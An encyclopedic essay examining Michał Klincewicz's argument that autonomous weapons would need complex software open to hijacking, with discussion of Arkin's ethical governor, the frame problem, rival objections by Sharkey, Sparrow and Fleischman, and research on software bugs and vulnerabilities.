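# Michał Klincewicz on autonomous weapons, the frame problem and computer security

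## The moral case for autonomous weapons and Klincewicz's argument against it

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015), published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, the philosopher Michał Klincewicz responds to a moral argument for deploying weapons that choose their own targets. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has done most to develop that argument. Klincewicz argues that a weapon would need enormously complex software to obey the laws of war by itself, that attackers could break into software that complex, and that the danger of a hijacked weapon outweighs the good a law-abiding one would do.

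Klincewicz wrote the article as a postdoctoral researcher at Humboldt University's Berlin School of Mind and Brain. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's profile *Michal Klincewicz* now lists him as an assistant professor of computational cognitive science at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. His online CV (Klincewicz, 2025) lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and a doctorate in philosophy, and the article draws on both fields.

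### The weapons and the rules

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This closely follows a 2012 directive from the US Department of Defense, which Klincewicz cites. The department revised the directive in 2023 but barely changed the definition. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the new text drops the word "human" before "operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full wording, under which a weapon that can attack without further input still counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s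 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains.

The definition is broad enough to include some fairly simple machines. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if it isn't a friendly one. The Harpy has no way of knowing what the radar is attached to, so it would dive on a school with a radar on its roof as readily as on an anti-aircraft battery. Klincewicz has in mind far more capable machines that could replace soldiers, even in a city where militants dress as civilians, so his argument hardly applies to a weapon like the Harpy.

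The laws of war are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Their principle of distinction requires fighters to attack only military targets, and their principle of proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the military advantage gained. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may use force in a given mission. Commanders can change the rules of engagement from one operation to the next, but not the laws of war.

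### Arkin's case and the ethical governor

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin starts from how people behave in war, drawing on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% of these troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Just over half of the soldiers and fewer than half of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger, heavy exposure to combat or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and violations were also more common among those who had lost a team member.

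These are self-reports, and a kick is far less serious than a massacre. But Arkin's argument relies on the link with anger, because a robot does not get angry or grieve for its friends. It also does not tire. He adds that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is certain of a target's identity. It may one day have better sensors than human eyes and combine information from many sources faster than a person could. He also suggests that it could watch the human soldiers beside it and report their violations.

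Arkin compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, not with a perfect standard. He thinks the machines can do better than soldiers and that fewer civilians would die as a result. Klincewicz summarizes this case more narrowly, concentrating on stress, battle fatigue and soldiers who act outside the chain of command. He says little about sensors or the robot's freedom to take risks. The omission does little to weaken his argument, since a hijacker would also have the use of the robot's good sensors.

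Arkin proposes a software component called the ethical governor to make a robot behave as he hopes. The component is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits, and it sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

When the control software proposes to fire, the governor first converts evidence from sensors and mission intelligence into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital. It then retrieves the constraints in force. Prohibitions from the laws of war are kept in long-term storage, while constraints from the rules of engagement last for a single mission. In the prototype, which Arkin's laboratory built in a simulator, one prohibition applies whenever the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

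The governor uses an IF-THEN rule to decide whether the weapon may fire. If any prohibition applies, the weapon does not fire. If none applies, the governor looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction in the rules of engagement to attack targets of this kind, and without at least one the weapon does not fire. If there is an obligation, a further routine searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that neutralises the target with the least harm to bystanders. If every option would do too much harm for the military value of the target, the weapon does not fire. The governor can veto an attack or make it less destructive, but it never initiates one, and it reports the reason for a veto to the operator.

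Klincewicz presents this as the strongest case for AWS. A soldier may know the rules and still break them in a rage, whereas a robot with a working governor could not fire until the rules allowed it. If that were true in the field, he reasons, states would have a moral duty to replace as many soldiers as they could. Arkin has also supplied a design, and Klincewicz admires its detail.

Klincewicz objects to how the rule gets its evidence. The IF part is only as reliable as the statements fed into it, and somebody or something has to work out which facts matter and recognise a hospital as a hospital. At this step, Klincewicz writes, the software "performs a bit of magic". Sharkey had already made much the same complaint, calling the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on other systems nobody has yet developed. Arkin concedes much of this, listing target discrimination and the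 translation of treaties into a form a machine can use among the "daunting problems" that remain.

### The argument in seven steps

Klincewicz does not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. AWS whose justification is that they behave better than soldiers must keep to the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
2. To do that, they need at least an approximate solution to two problems. The frame problem is how a machine can pick out what is relevant to its action without examining everything else. The representation problem is how its internal symbols or states come to stand for things in the world, such as a civilian or a hospital.
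3. Any solution will take the form of very complex software.
4. Complex software has bugs (errors in the program's logic), and attackers can exploit some of them.
5. Attackers could therefore hijack AWS, that is, take control of them away from their owners, and no remedy is good enough to prevent it.
6. The harm from hijacked AWS outweighs the wrongs that law-abiding AWS would prevent.
7. The moral case for deploying AWS is therefore undermined.

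Together, these premises present Arkin with a dilemma. A weapon that lacks the software in premise 2 will either act rashly or sit idle while it computes endless consequences. Klincewicz illustrates both failures with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of robots sent to fetch a battery. A weapon that has the software, however, is vulnerable to capture. Klincewicz finds the same conflict in the 2012 US directive, which requires both weapons robust enough to avoid unintended attacks and safeguards against tampering. In his view, meeting the first requirement makes the second hard or impossible to meet.

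Klincewicz's argument depends almost entirely on hijacking. A bug might also make a weapon fire too early and kill a friendly soldier, but he doesn't think this seriously damages the case for AWS. Engineers would find such faults over time, and the remaining accidents might be acceptable if they were rare enough. He considers it more serious for a criminal or terrorist group to take command of the weapon. But in the 2015 paper he doesn't argue for premise 6, the claim that this would be worse than soldiers' crimes. He says in a note that he takes it for granted and that a rigorous defence is outside the paper's scope. He returned to the claim in a 2018 article.

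He also states his conclusion at two different strengths. In the abstract he says that "one of the moral justifications" for deployment is undermined, which is all that the premises support. By the end of the article he says that the only viable way to minimise the risks is never to deploy AWS. This is hard to fault as advice on minimising that one risk, but a verdict on deployment would need more support, because in premise 6 he weighs hijacking against the misconduct of soldiers and leaves out the military advantages that a government would also consider.

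Klincewicz deliberately limits his argument to whether the risks of using AWS are acceptable, and he passes no judgment on research into them. He grants that engineers will overcome the technical obstacles, in part because more than 40 countries were already investing in military robotics. He sets aside long-term predictions, such as that robots will make wars easier to start or cause human extinction, because they don't address the more immediate fear that an enemy will get these weapons first. He leaves out generally intelligent AI that could reprogram itself for the same reason.

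### How it differs from other objections

Most critics of AWS had started from other objections. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), which Klincewicz cites, Sharkey warned that autonomous targeting could breach the principles of distinction and proportionality. His 2012 article gives the reasons. Sensors may be able to detect that something is a human being, but not much more. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Machines also lack the common sense that soldiers use in place of a fuller definition.

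Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is limiting the harm of an attack, and software can already help choose the bomb that kills 50 children in a school instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given the school, and he thinks only an accountable commander can make that judgment. Sharkey also suspects that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, though he allows that some unforeseen advance could change his mind. His point about common sense is very close to Klincewicz's premise 2, but Klincewicz supposes that the machine does acquire the ability and asks what else comes with it.

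The philosopher Robert Sparrow set machine competence aside altogether. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he imagines an AWS that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, with no malfunction and for reasons of its own. Who should stand trial? Sparrow's premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians. He then goes through the candidates:

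- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
- The commanding officer gave the order to deploy, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control the choice.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

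Sparrow concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is unethical because of the responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to answer for what they do.

The main reply, in Simpson and Müller's (2015) *Just War and Robots' Killings*, uses that comparison to argue the opposite. They point out that few people doubt that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for killings by its child soldiers. It is negligent to give a dangerous task, such as fighting or driving a car, to someone not competent to do it, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. The same applies to anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot.

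Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. If a properly built bridge collapses under rainfall expected only once in 300 years, no one is to blame, and this is not a reason to stop building bridges. They think the real question for robots, as for bridges, is how reliable they must be and whether the remaining risk falls fairly on the people exposed to it. This seems right whenever the deploying side knows roughly how often the machine goes wrong. It is less convincing where nobody could have known, which is the sort of case that worried Sparrow.

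In 2016, Sparrow argued instead from respect for the enemy. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, trace the idea to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even killing in war must preserve a relationship between persons, in which the attacker acknowledges the target as a human being who has, or lacks, a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, nobody acknowledges the enemy in this way or decides that he should die. He concedes that an officer launched the weapon, and that the relationship might hold between the officer and the dead. Skerker and colleagues add that a weapon which spared more civilians could show more respect than the alternatives. They still see some merit in Sparrow's objection, and they base their own version on an implied contract between human combatants, who accept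 the risk of being killed by one another but not by machines.

Klincewicz does not cite Sparrow. He comes close to discussing the responsibility gap once, when he considers sealing a weapon off from all communication to keep hackers out and asks who would be responsible for innocent deaths if everyone had acted in good faith. His main argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a hijacked weapon is just as dangerous when the hijacker is clearly responsible for the deaths.

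The computer scientist William Fleischman is the critic whose method is closest to Klincewicz's. He treats the ethical governor as a software project and finds it hopeless. In *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015), he calls it a "fantasy" because combat changes too fast for anyone to specify in advance everything that might matter morally. An earlier conference paper, *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, compares the governor to the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, from which the software engineer David Parnas publicly withdrew.

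Fleischman's best example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Arkin cites the same disaster as a human failure, in which people under stress made new information fit what they already believed. Fleischman points to the ships' software, which had given the airliner a tracking label that had belonged to a landing fighter within the previous hour, so the crew could mistake a climbing passenger jet for a descending attacker. These accounts can both be true, which is a problem for the view that software will make up for human weakness.

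He also borrows a proof that a robot can face a choice between right and wrong that no algorithm can settle. This argument is much less persuasive, because the case is admittedly artificial and a soldier would be no better placed to work out the answer. Fleischman says that all such arguments "miss the main point". His own argument rests on the respect that combatants owe one another and that people owe their own humanity. He thinks they abandon this respect when they leave the decision to kill to a machine.

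Skerker and colleagues sort these objections by asking whether each would still stand if AWS achieved a just cause with the fewest possible casualties. Sparrow's appeal to respect would, but Sharkey's doubts about telling targets apart would not, since a good enough machine would remove them. Fleischman's case falls partly into each group. Skerker and colleagues mention hacking in passing, among the technical and political worries.

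That classification only half fits Klincewicz's argument. He objects to consequences, so he would have no complaint if nobody ever managed to hijack an AWS. But better AI would not remove his objection, because on his account the same advance that answers Sharkey also makes the weapons vulnerable to hackers.

Klincewicz needs to explain why he grants that engineers will solve the frame and representation problems, which they have failed to solve for decades, but not that they will learn to secure the resulting systems. The different treatment is fair only if exploitable bugs come from complexity itself and not just from how people write software today. If engineers could build very large programs without such bugs, or reliably find them before an attacker did, his objection would fail, as Sharkey's does.

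## Why obeying the laws of war raises the frame problem

The name "frame problem" covers two different difficulties, and Klincewicz's argument relies only on the broader one. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original in 1969, while using formal logic to represent the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with an example. A programmer writes one rule that gives an object a new colour when someone paints it, and another that gives it a new position when someone moves it. Someone then paints a red object blue and carries it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule says that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

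The programmer can add rules, known as frame axioms, about what each action leaves unchanged. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these rules, or nearly 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Logicians wanted to replace them with a single default rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. This rule has exceptions (someone might move the object into a pot of paint), so new facts must be able to overturn old conclusions, which classical logic doesn't allow. Logicians built other systems that do, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

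Philosophers took over the name for a wider problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can be sensitive to "context-dependent relevance". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophical versions only superficially related to the original. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It can now fill the cup, which matters if its job is to make tea, and the shelf is bare, which matters if its job is to clean the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for what matters in each context, but to recognise the context, the robot would have to pick out the relevant features of some wider situation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that anything might be relevant to what an action will do, so nobody can decide beforehand what to leave out. He called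 it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Klincewicz admits that philosophers disagree about how to state the frame problem and even about whether it exists. His argument requires only that a weapon must pick out the relevant facts about as well as a competent soldier, and that rules like Arkin's don't explain how it would do so.

### The battery and the bomb

Dennett illustrated the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but never infers that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out too, and the explosion destroys both the battery and the robot.

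The engineers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and that the wagon's wheels will make more revolutions than it has wheels. It is still deducing when the bomb goes off. Their last model, R2D1, is supposed to separate the relevant implications from the irrelevant ones, but it spends all its time identifying things to ignore. Ruling out irrelevant facts also takes time, so R2D1 loses its battery as well.

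In Klincewicz's dilemma, the weapon that freezes corresponds to the two later robots, and the weapon that acts rashly corresponds to R1. He writes that human soldiers at least know when to stop thinking.

Before Klincewicz, the computer scientist Gordon Briggs had applied Dennett's robots to autonomous weapons. In 2012 he used them to examine Arkin's ethical governor, the component that must approve each attack. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down someone else's red tower, but knocks it down when told to stand in front of it and go straight. The programmer can add a rule about going straight, but then also needs one for a red tower hidden behind another, and one for a neighbouring tower that might topple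 into it. The robot's ethical reasoning is perfect throughout, but it makes mistakes in working out which facts to use.

Freezing is the less harmful half of the dilemma, since a frozen weapon kills no civilians and the governor withholds fire by default anyway. But the weapon loses its usefulness, and with it the case for replacing soldiers. Briggs points out that paralysis might also persuade decision-makers to leave out the ethical software altogether. A weapon that froze in testing could then act rashly in service.

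I also doubt that the law demands anything like R1D1's diligence. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, and that courts judge them on the information reasonably available at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench has to notice that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but the pilot of a fast jet usually can't, and the law doesn't require it. So a weapon may stop processing long before it has considered everything. Fodor replied to this sort of argument that somebody still has to say where the boundary goes. I think the remaining part of the dilemma is getting the weapon to stop in roughly the right place.

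### What the symbols stand for

Before a weapon can search for what is relevant, it needs internal representations of the things in front of it. Dennett's story about robots assumes they already have these. R1's plan, for example, is the command PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t), and the story assumes that "Wagon" refers to the wagon. On a real street, nobody has linked the weapon's symbols to objects in advance. Klincewicz calls this the representation problem, and he credits an anonymous reviewer with pressing him to discuss it.

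Part of the problem is ordinary machine vision, such as telling a person with an assault rifle from a person with a metal tube or a folded umbrella, an example from Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016). But even a perfect camera would not be enough to identify combatants. In many war zones men carry guns as a matter of honour, and a tank in a playground may be decommissioned. A soldier lying still may be unconscious or waiting in ambush. The right label depends on the surroundings, so the weapon has to determine which parts of them are relevant, which is the frame problem.

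Disguise makes this harder because the enemy is trying to make the weapon misclassify people. Klincewicz wants a weapon in a city to adjust as a soldier would and recognize that an apparent civilian is a suicide bomber. Militants who learn that the weapon looks for rifles will hide their rifles, so a fixed list of signs will soon stop working.

Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello had raised a similar worry in their 2012 chapter *Robotic Warfare*. As Wood and Sparrow describe it, the argument was about intentions more than relevance, because telling combatants from noncombatants often requires attributing mental states to people. Guarini and Bello said that nobody should be optimistic about using robots among civilians until the technology had improved a great deal, but they did not say that robots could never comply with the law.

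Wood answers that the law doesn't require mind-reading. Soldiers who want to surrender must express it clearly, for instance by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and machines can recognise such gestures. This answer works well for surrender but helps less with a militant in civilian clothes, who tries to give no sign of being a combatant.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

Klincewicz tests his claim on one of Arkin's examples, from the MissionLab software used in Arkin's laboratory. An unmanned aircraft has encountered and "discriminated" an enemy convoy inside a designated kill zone. A regional hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a "clearly identifiable" lone taxi is to the south. When the command to use lethal force reaches the governor, the software has to "assess" whether the attack is permissible.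 It then "determines" that an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies at this level of military necessity.

Klincewicz objects to the verbs. If the aircraft has already encountered, discriminated and identified these things, it has already turned its sensor readings into representations of a convoy, a hospital and a taxi, so the representation problem is already solved. If the governor can assess and determine, it already has a way to find the facts that bear on the attack, which is what the frame problem is about.

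The taxi shows what the description leaves out. It might be empty or carrying a family. The driver might be a lookout for the convoy, or might have stopped on seeing the aircraft. A human analyst watching the video would wonder about some of these possibilities without ever considering the taxi's licence number. The scenario doesn't explain how the governor would do the same.

Klincewicz overstates the point a little. People drew the kill zone and wrote the order to engage convoys, and they presumably supplied the level of military necessity too, since Arkin lists judging it in the field among the abilities that machines won't have soon. This makes the governor easier to build, but the more judgment people supply beforehand, the less the weapon obeys the laws of war by itself.

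### Would better vision be enough?

Klincewicz calls it "overly optimistic" to think that a weapon could do without a theory of relevance if it had simple IF-THEN rules and good enough computer vision. Assessing military necessity or picking out a target means searching a very large space of possibilities that nobody has properly specified, so the weapon would still face the frame problem.

Proportionality is the best evidence for his view. According to Sparrow, the number of civilian deaths an attack may knowingly cause depends on the military advantage of destroying the target, the other ways of attacking it or achieving the same objective, the weapons available, and what will happen if the attacker waits. A camera might show how many people are on the apartment building's balconies, but it can't show how much the convoy matters to the battle.

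Some legal scholars think that critics ask too much of autonomous weapons. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the claim that these weapons can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. Wood argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons. Some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by sound or ground vibration, and might mistake a construction vehicle for a tank. A commander has to weigh that risk before using one. The attack may still be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough and no more discriminating weapon is available.

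On this account, the commander decides what is relevant and the weapon only has to recognise tanks. This seems right as a point about the law, and it means an autonomous weapon can be lawful without solving the frame problem. But it doesn't help with the weapon in Arkin's moral argument, which replaces a soldier in the street, because that soldier's commander can't foresee everything the soldier will meet.

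### Settings with few surprises

In some settings, though, people can decide in advance almost everything a weapon must take into account. For decades, most navies have used automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles, and these guns can select targets largely by speed and heading. The philosophers' frame problem hardly arises here, for the same reason that it doesn't arise in chess: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, early AI succeeded in narrow domains where the set of possibly relevant facts was fixed and known.

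Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but he extends the point to anti-submarine warfare, air-to-air combat and attacks on enemy artillery and air defences. There are few civilians underwater, and military aircraft and radars are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones. He reports that Guarini and Bello also conceded that in very restricted areas it may be reasonable to treat everyone carrying a weapon as a combatant. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly suggest that milder forms of human control may be enough for defences against rockets and missiles, as opposed to weapons that pick targets of opportunity among civilians.

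Some of the dilemma remains. Sparrow thinks recognising a disabled enemy is still hard even at sea, because a warship that has lost its guns may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. Wood suggests that a weapon that cannot recognise a disabled enemy could be limited to a single strike, so that it could not return to kill the wounded. A setting may also contain more surprises than expected. The *Vincennes*, for example, was defending itself against aircraft when it shot down an airliner.

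Still, premise 2 is false, or very nearly false, of missile defence. This barely weakens Klincewicz's argument, because nobody justifies a ship's anti-missile gun by saying that sailors commit atrocities in a rage. The misconduct that Arkin cites comes from a war fought among civilians, where nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand.

### Complying with the law without reasoning from it

Another way around premise 2 is to deny that a weapon must reason about the law. Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, discusses this option in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) after explaining why reasoning about the law is so hard. He points out that a 1977 treaty requires "all reasonable precautions" to protect civilians in attacks at sea or from the air, and that what this rule requires depends entirely on what "reasonable" means. Rules also depend on other rules. Lawyers usually interpret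 a 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously" as a ban on assassination, which a newcomer would not guess from the wording.

Klincewicz's hardest case is an unmarked civilian vehicle that is collecting the wounded. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles collecting the wounded, partly because insurgents also use such vehicles to recover weapons. But the Conventions protect medical vehicles so that the wounded can get help, and an unmarked vehicle may be providing that help. To weigh these rules correctly, a soldier has to understand the purpose of each.

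But commanders may only want a machine that acts lawfully, however it works inside. Engineers could train a network on examples of lawful conduct, as they train a chatbot on text, without writing down any rules. Schieman is somewhat sympathetic to this reply, and says all sides in a war might be considerably better off if such machines worked.

One of Klincewicz's doubts rests on the philosophical difference between conforming to a rule and following it. As he types, he conforms to a possible rule that requires wearing shoes at the computer, but no such rule guides him. The difference matters if choosing who lives and dies requires a real moral agent. It does little to weaken Arkin's argument, which rests on how many civilians survive.

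His other doubts are harder to dismiss. A trained network might learn something that closely resembles the ban on targeting civilians, but with exceptions that nobody discovers until the weapon encounters one. Engineers can't find the rule by inspecting the network. Nobody can find it by inspecting a soldier's brain either, but commanders have much more experience with how soldiers apply rules to new cases than with how networks do. Schieman also describes learned systems as brittle, good with cases that resemble their training data but poor with unfamiliar ones.

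### What learned networks change

Klincewicz noted in 2015 that neural networks might avoid the frame problem, because it might arise only for computers that work entirely with symbols and rules of inference, as Dennett's robots do. A neural network works instead by statistical association between connected nodes. Some philosophers doubt that networks avoid the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites arguments that it arises for them as well.

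He saw more promise in hybrid systems, which combine the two approaches. One borrows from the global workspace model, a theory of how conscious and unconscious processes in the brain work together. Many unconscious processes run in parallel and sort incoming information by its relevance to current goals. They pass the results to a shared workspace, where a symbol-based system makes deductions from them. If R1D1 sorted information this way first, it would start with deductions about the bomb and never reach the ones about the walls.

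Sophisticated programs built on alternatives to symbols did not exist in a finished form, and Klincewicz called them "merely a promissory note". He added in an endnote that he had not explicitly considered solutions involving machine learning.

Machine learning has since delivered much of what was promised. Large language models are neural networks, and they handle questions and tasks on an open-ended range of subjects without anyone listing the relevant facts for each. If a current model is given a description of a battery and a bomb on the same wagon, its output will mention the bomb. Schieman's remark about brittleness is also out of date, at least as a general description of learned systems. He allowed for this when he wrote that new abilities might emerge as networks grew.

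The way these models work helps explain why they don't freeze. Most are transformers, a type of network that processes text in small fragments. For each fragment, the network scores how much every earlier fragment should count, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the information in those proportions. It repeats this through many layers, but the computation per fragment has a fixed limit. A transformer can give irrelevant facts weights close to zero and continue, whereas R2D1 dismissed them one by one until it ran out of time.

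A network that always answers on time can still be wrong. If training hasn't taught it to give weight to the fact that matters, it will act anyway, as R1 did. So learned networks remove most of the risk of freezing, and they reduce the risk of acting rashly by an amount that depends on the setting. Skill at conversation or programming is weak evidence of how well a network would judge a street full of disguised fighters who are trying to mislead it.

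Premise 3, that any solution will take the form of very complex software, has held up less well than premise 2. Klincewicz imagined a program with many search algorithms, each designed for one kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or enemy fighters in a dense forest. That program would be complex in the way an operating system is, and Schieman puts a typical operating system at around 100 million lines of code. The code that runs a large neural network can be far shorter, because it mostly repeats a few operations on huge tables of numbers. The complexity is in those numbers, the network's weights, which are set by training and which no programmer can read as instructions.

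The premise therefore still holds if "complex" means that nobody fully understands the system, but not if it means that programmers must write a vast amount of intricate code to deal with relevance. Klincewicz's next step needs the second meaning, because it relies on research that links the number of bugs to a program's size, algorithms and features. A badly set weight is not a programming mistake, so we can't assume that research applies to it. An autonomous weapon would still need plenty of ordinary software for its sensors, navigation and communications, but so does a remotely piloted drone. If the ability to obey the law makes a weapon easier to hijack than a drone, most of the extra weakness must come from the neural network.

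## Whether complex software makes a weapon open to hijacking

Klincewicz argues that complex software makes a weapon open to hijacking because complex programs have more bugs and attackers use bugs to take control. He treats both claims as close to common knowledge, starting from a programmers' joke that a working program is one with only unobserved bugs. The evidence is good for the first claim but weaker for the second, and the best-known attacks on drones don't work the way he describes.

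### Complexity and bugs

A bug may stay hidden until rare circumstances bring it out, as in three famous cases Klincewicz mentions. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, partly because two of its routines could get out of step when an operator typed quickly. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because it reused code from Ariane 4 that couldn't handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. In 1991, after a tiny rounding error in its timekeeping had built up over days of continuous running, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia missed an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

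These cases are good evidence that small errors can kill people, but weaker evidence that complex software makes a weapon open to hijacking. The Patriot error was in simple arithmetic, and nobody attacked any of the three systems.

Klincewicz cites two studies for the general link between complexity and bugs. In *Predicting Software Development Errors Using Software Complexity Metrics*, Khoshgoftaar and Munson (1990) related measures of a program's size and structure to the number of errors in it. Their models largely confirmed that longer programs contain more errors. This supports the first step of the argument, though they counted ordinary programming errors and did not identify which ones an attacker could use.

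Klincewicz seems to have misread *Reducing Features to Improve Bug Prediction* (2009), by Shivaji, Whitehead and colleagues. He cites it for the claim that the number of features in a program helps to predict its bugs. A program's features are ordinarily the things it can do, but the researchers use the word for the inputs to a machine-learning classifier, and they point out that these differ from software features. Their classifier predicts whether a change to a program introduces a bug. Its inputs include the words and operators in the code, the author of the change and the hour of day, and one project produced 41,942 of them. The classifier worked best after the researchers discarded around nine-tenths of these inputs. That result has no bearing on whether programs that do more have more bugs.

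### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Klincewicz uses the buffer overflow as his example of a bug that lets an attacker in. This happens when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data and fails to check the data's length. Data that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully may get the computer to run it as commands.

Most bugs offer no such opening. Klincewicz writes that people in computer security typically consider bugs to be vulnerabilities, and cites Krsul's 1998 dissertation, *Software vulnerability analysis*, for this. But Krsul reserves the term "vulnerability" for failures that violate a security policy. A program that crashes on a leap day has a bug but may have no vulnerability. A program can also be vulnerable without having a bug, for example if its access permissions work for every legitimate user but are broad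 enough to let an intruder in.

Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (2015), tested the connection on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Using 374,686 bug tracker entries and 703 vulnerabilities, they checked whether files with many bugs before a release were more likely to have vulnerabilities in the following year. They were, but only slightly. The 20 files with the most bugs per line and the 20 with the most vulnerabilities per line did not overlap in any of the five releases. Past security bugs and requests for new features were better predictors. So Klincewicz may be right that adding features makes software less secure, even though the study he cites doesn't show it.

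Other researchers have compared complexity with vulnerabilities directly. In *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, Shin and Williams (2008) measured the complexity of the part of Mozilla's software that runs JavaScript in nine ways. None of the measures had a correlation above 0.30 with security problems, where 1 is a perfect match. In a companion study, Shin and Williams (2008) found that such measures raised few false alarms but missed many vulnerable pieces of code.

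Later results support Klincewicz somewhat more. *Assessing Vulnerability in Smart Contracts* (2024) summarises work by Shin and others on two larger projects, in which 24 of 28 measures, 13 of them measures of complexity, helped to predict vulnerabilities. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues trained a classifier on 23 simple measures, using more than 220,000 functions from open-source programs. It scored about 20% on a scale that penalises both false alarms and misses, against about 4% for guessing, so the measures do help to predict vulnerabilities, but only weakly. Some of that predictive power may also come from the amount of code rather than its complexity. According to *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), earlier researchers found that most of one standard set of measures no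 longer predicted faults after they allowed for the amount of code.

All these studies are about where in a program vulnerabilities occur. An attacker needs only one, anywhere in the program, and Klincewicz has better evidence that complex software is likely to contain one, since hundreds were found in Chromium's four million lines. But he lacks evidence that complexity itself is the cause. Buffer overflows are common in C and C++ because programmers must check lengths themselves, while other languages check automatically. Android did not get simpler between 2019 and 2024, yet Google reported that memory errors of this broad kind fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in that time, after its engineers began writing most new code in safer languages.

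### The flood of flaws in 2026

AI has lately made it much easier to find the bugs that Klincewicz says are always there. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, and that a separate tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The total for 2025 was 48,150. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that, according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI.

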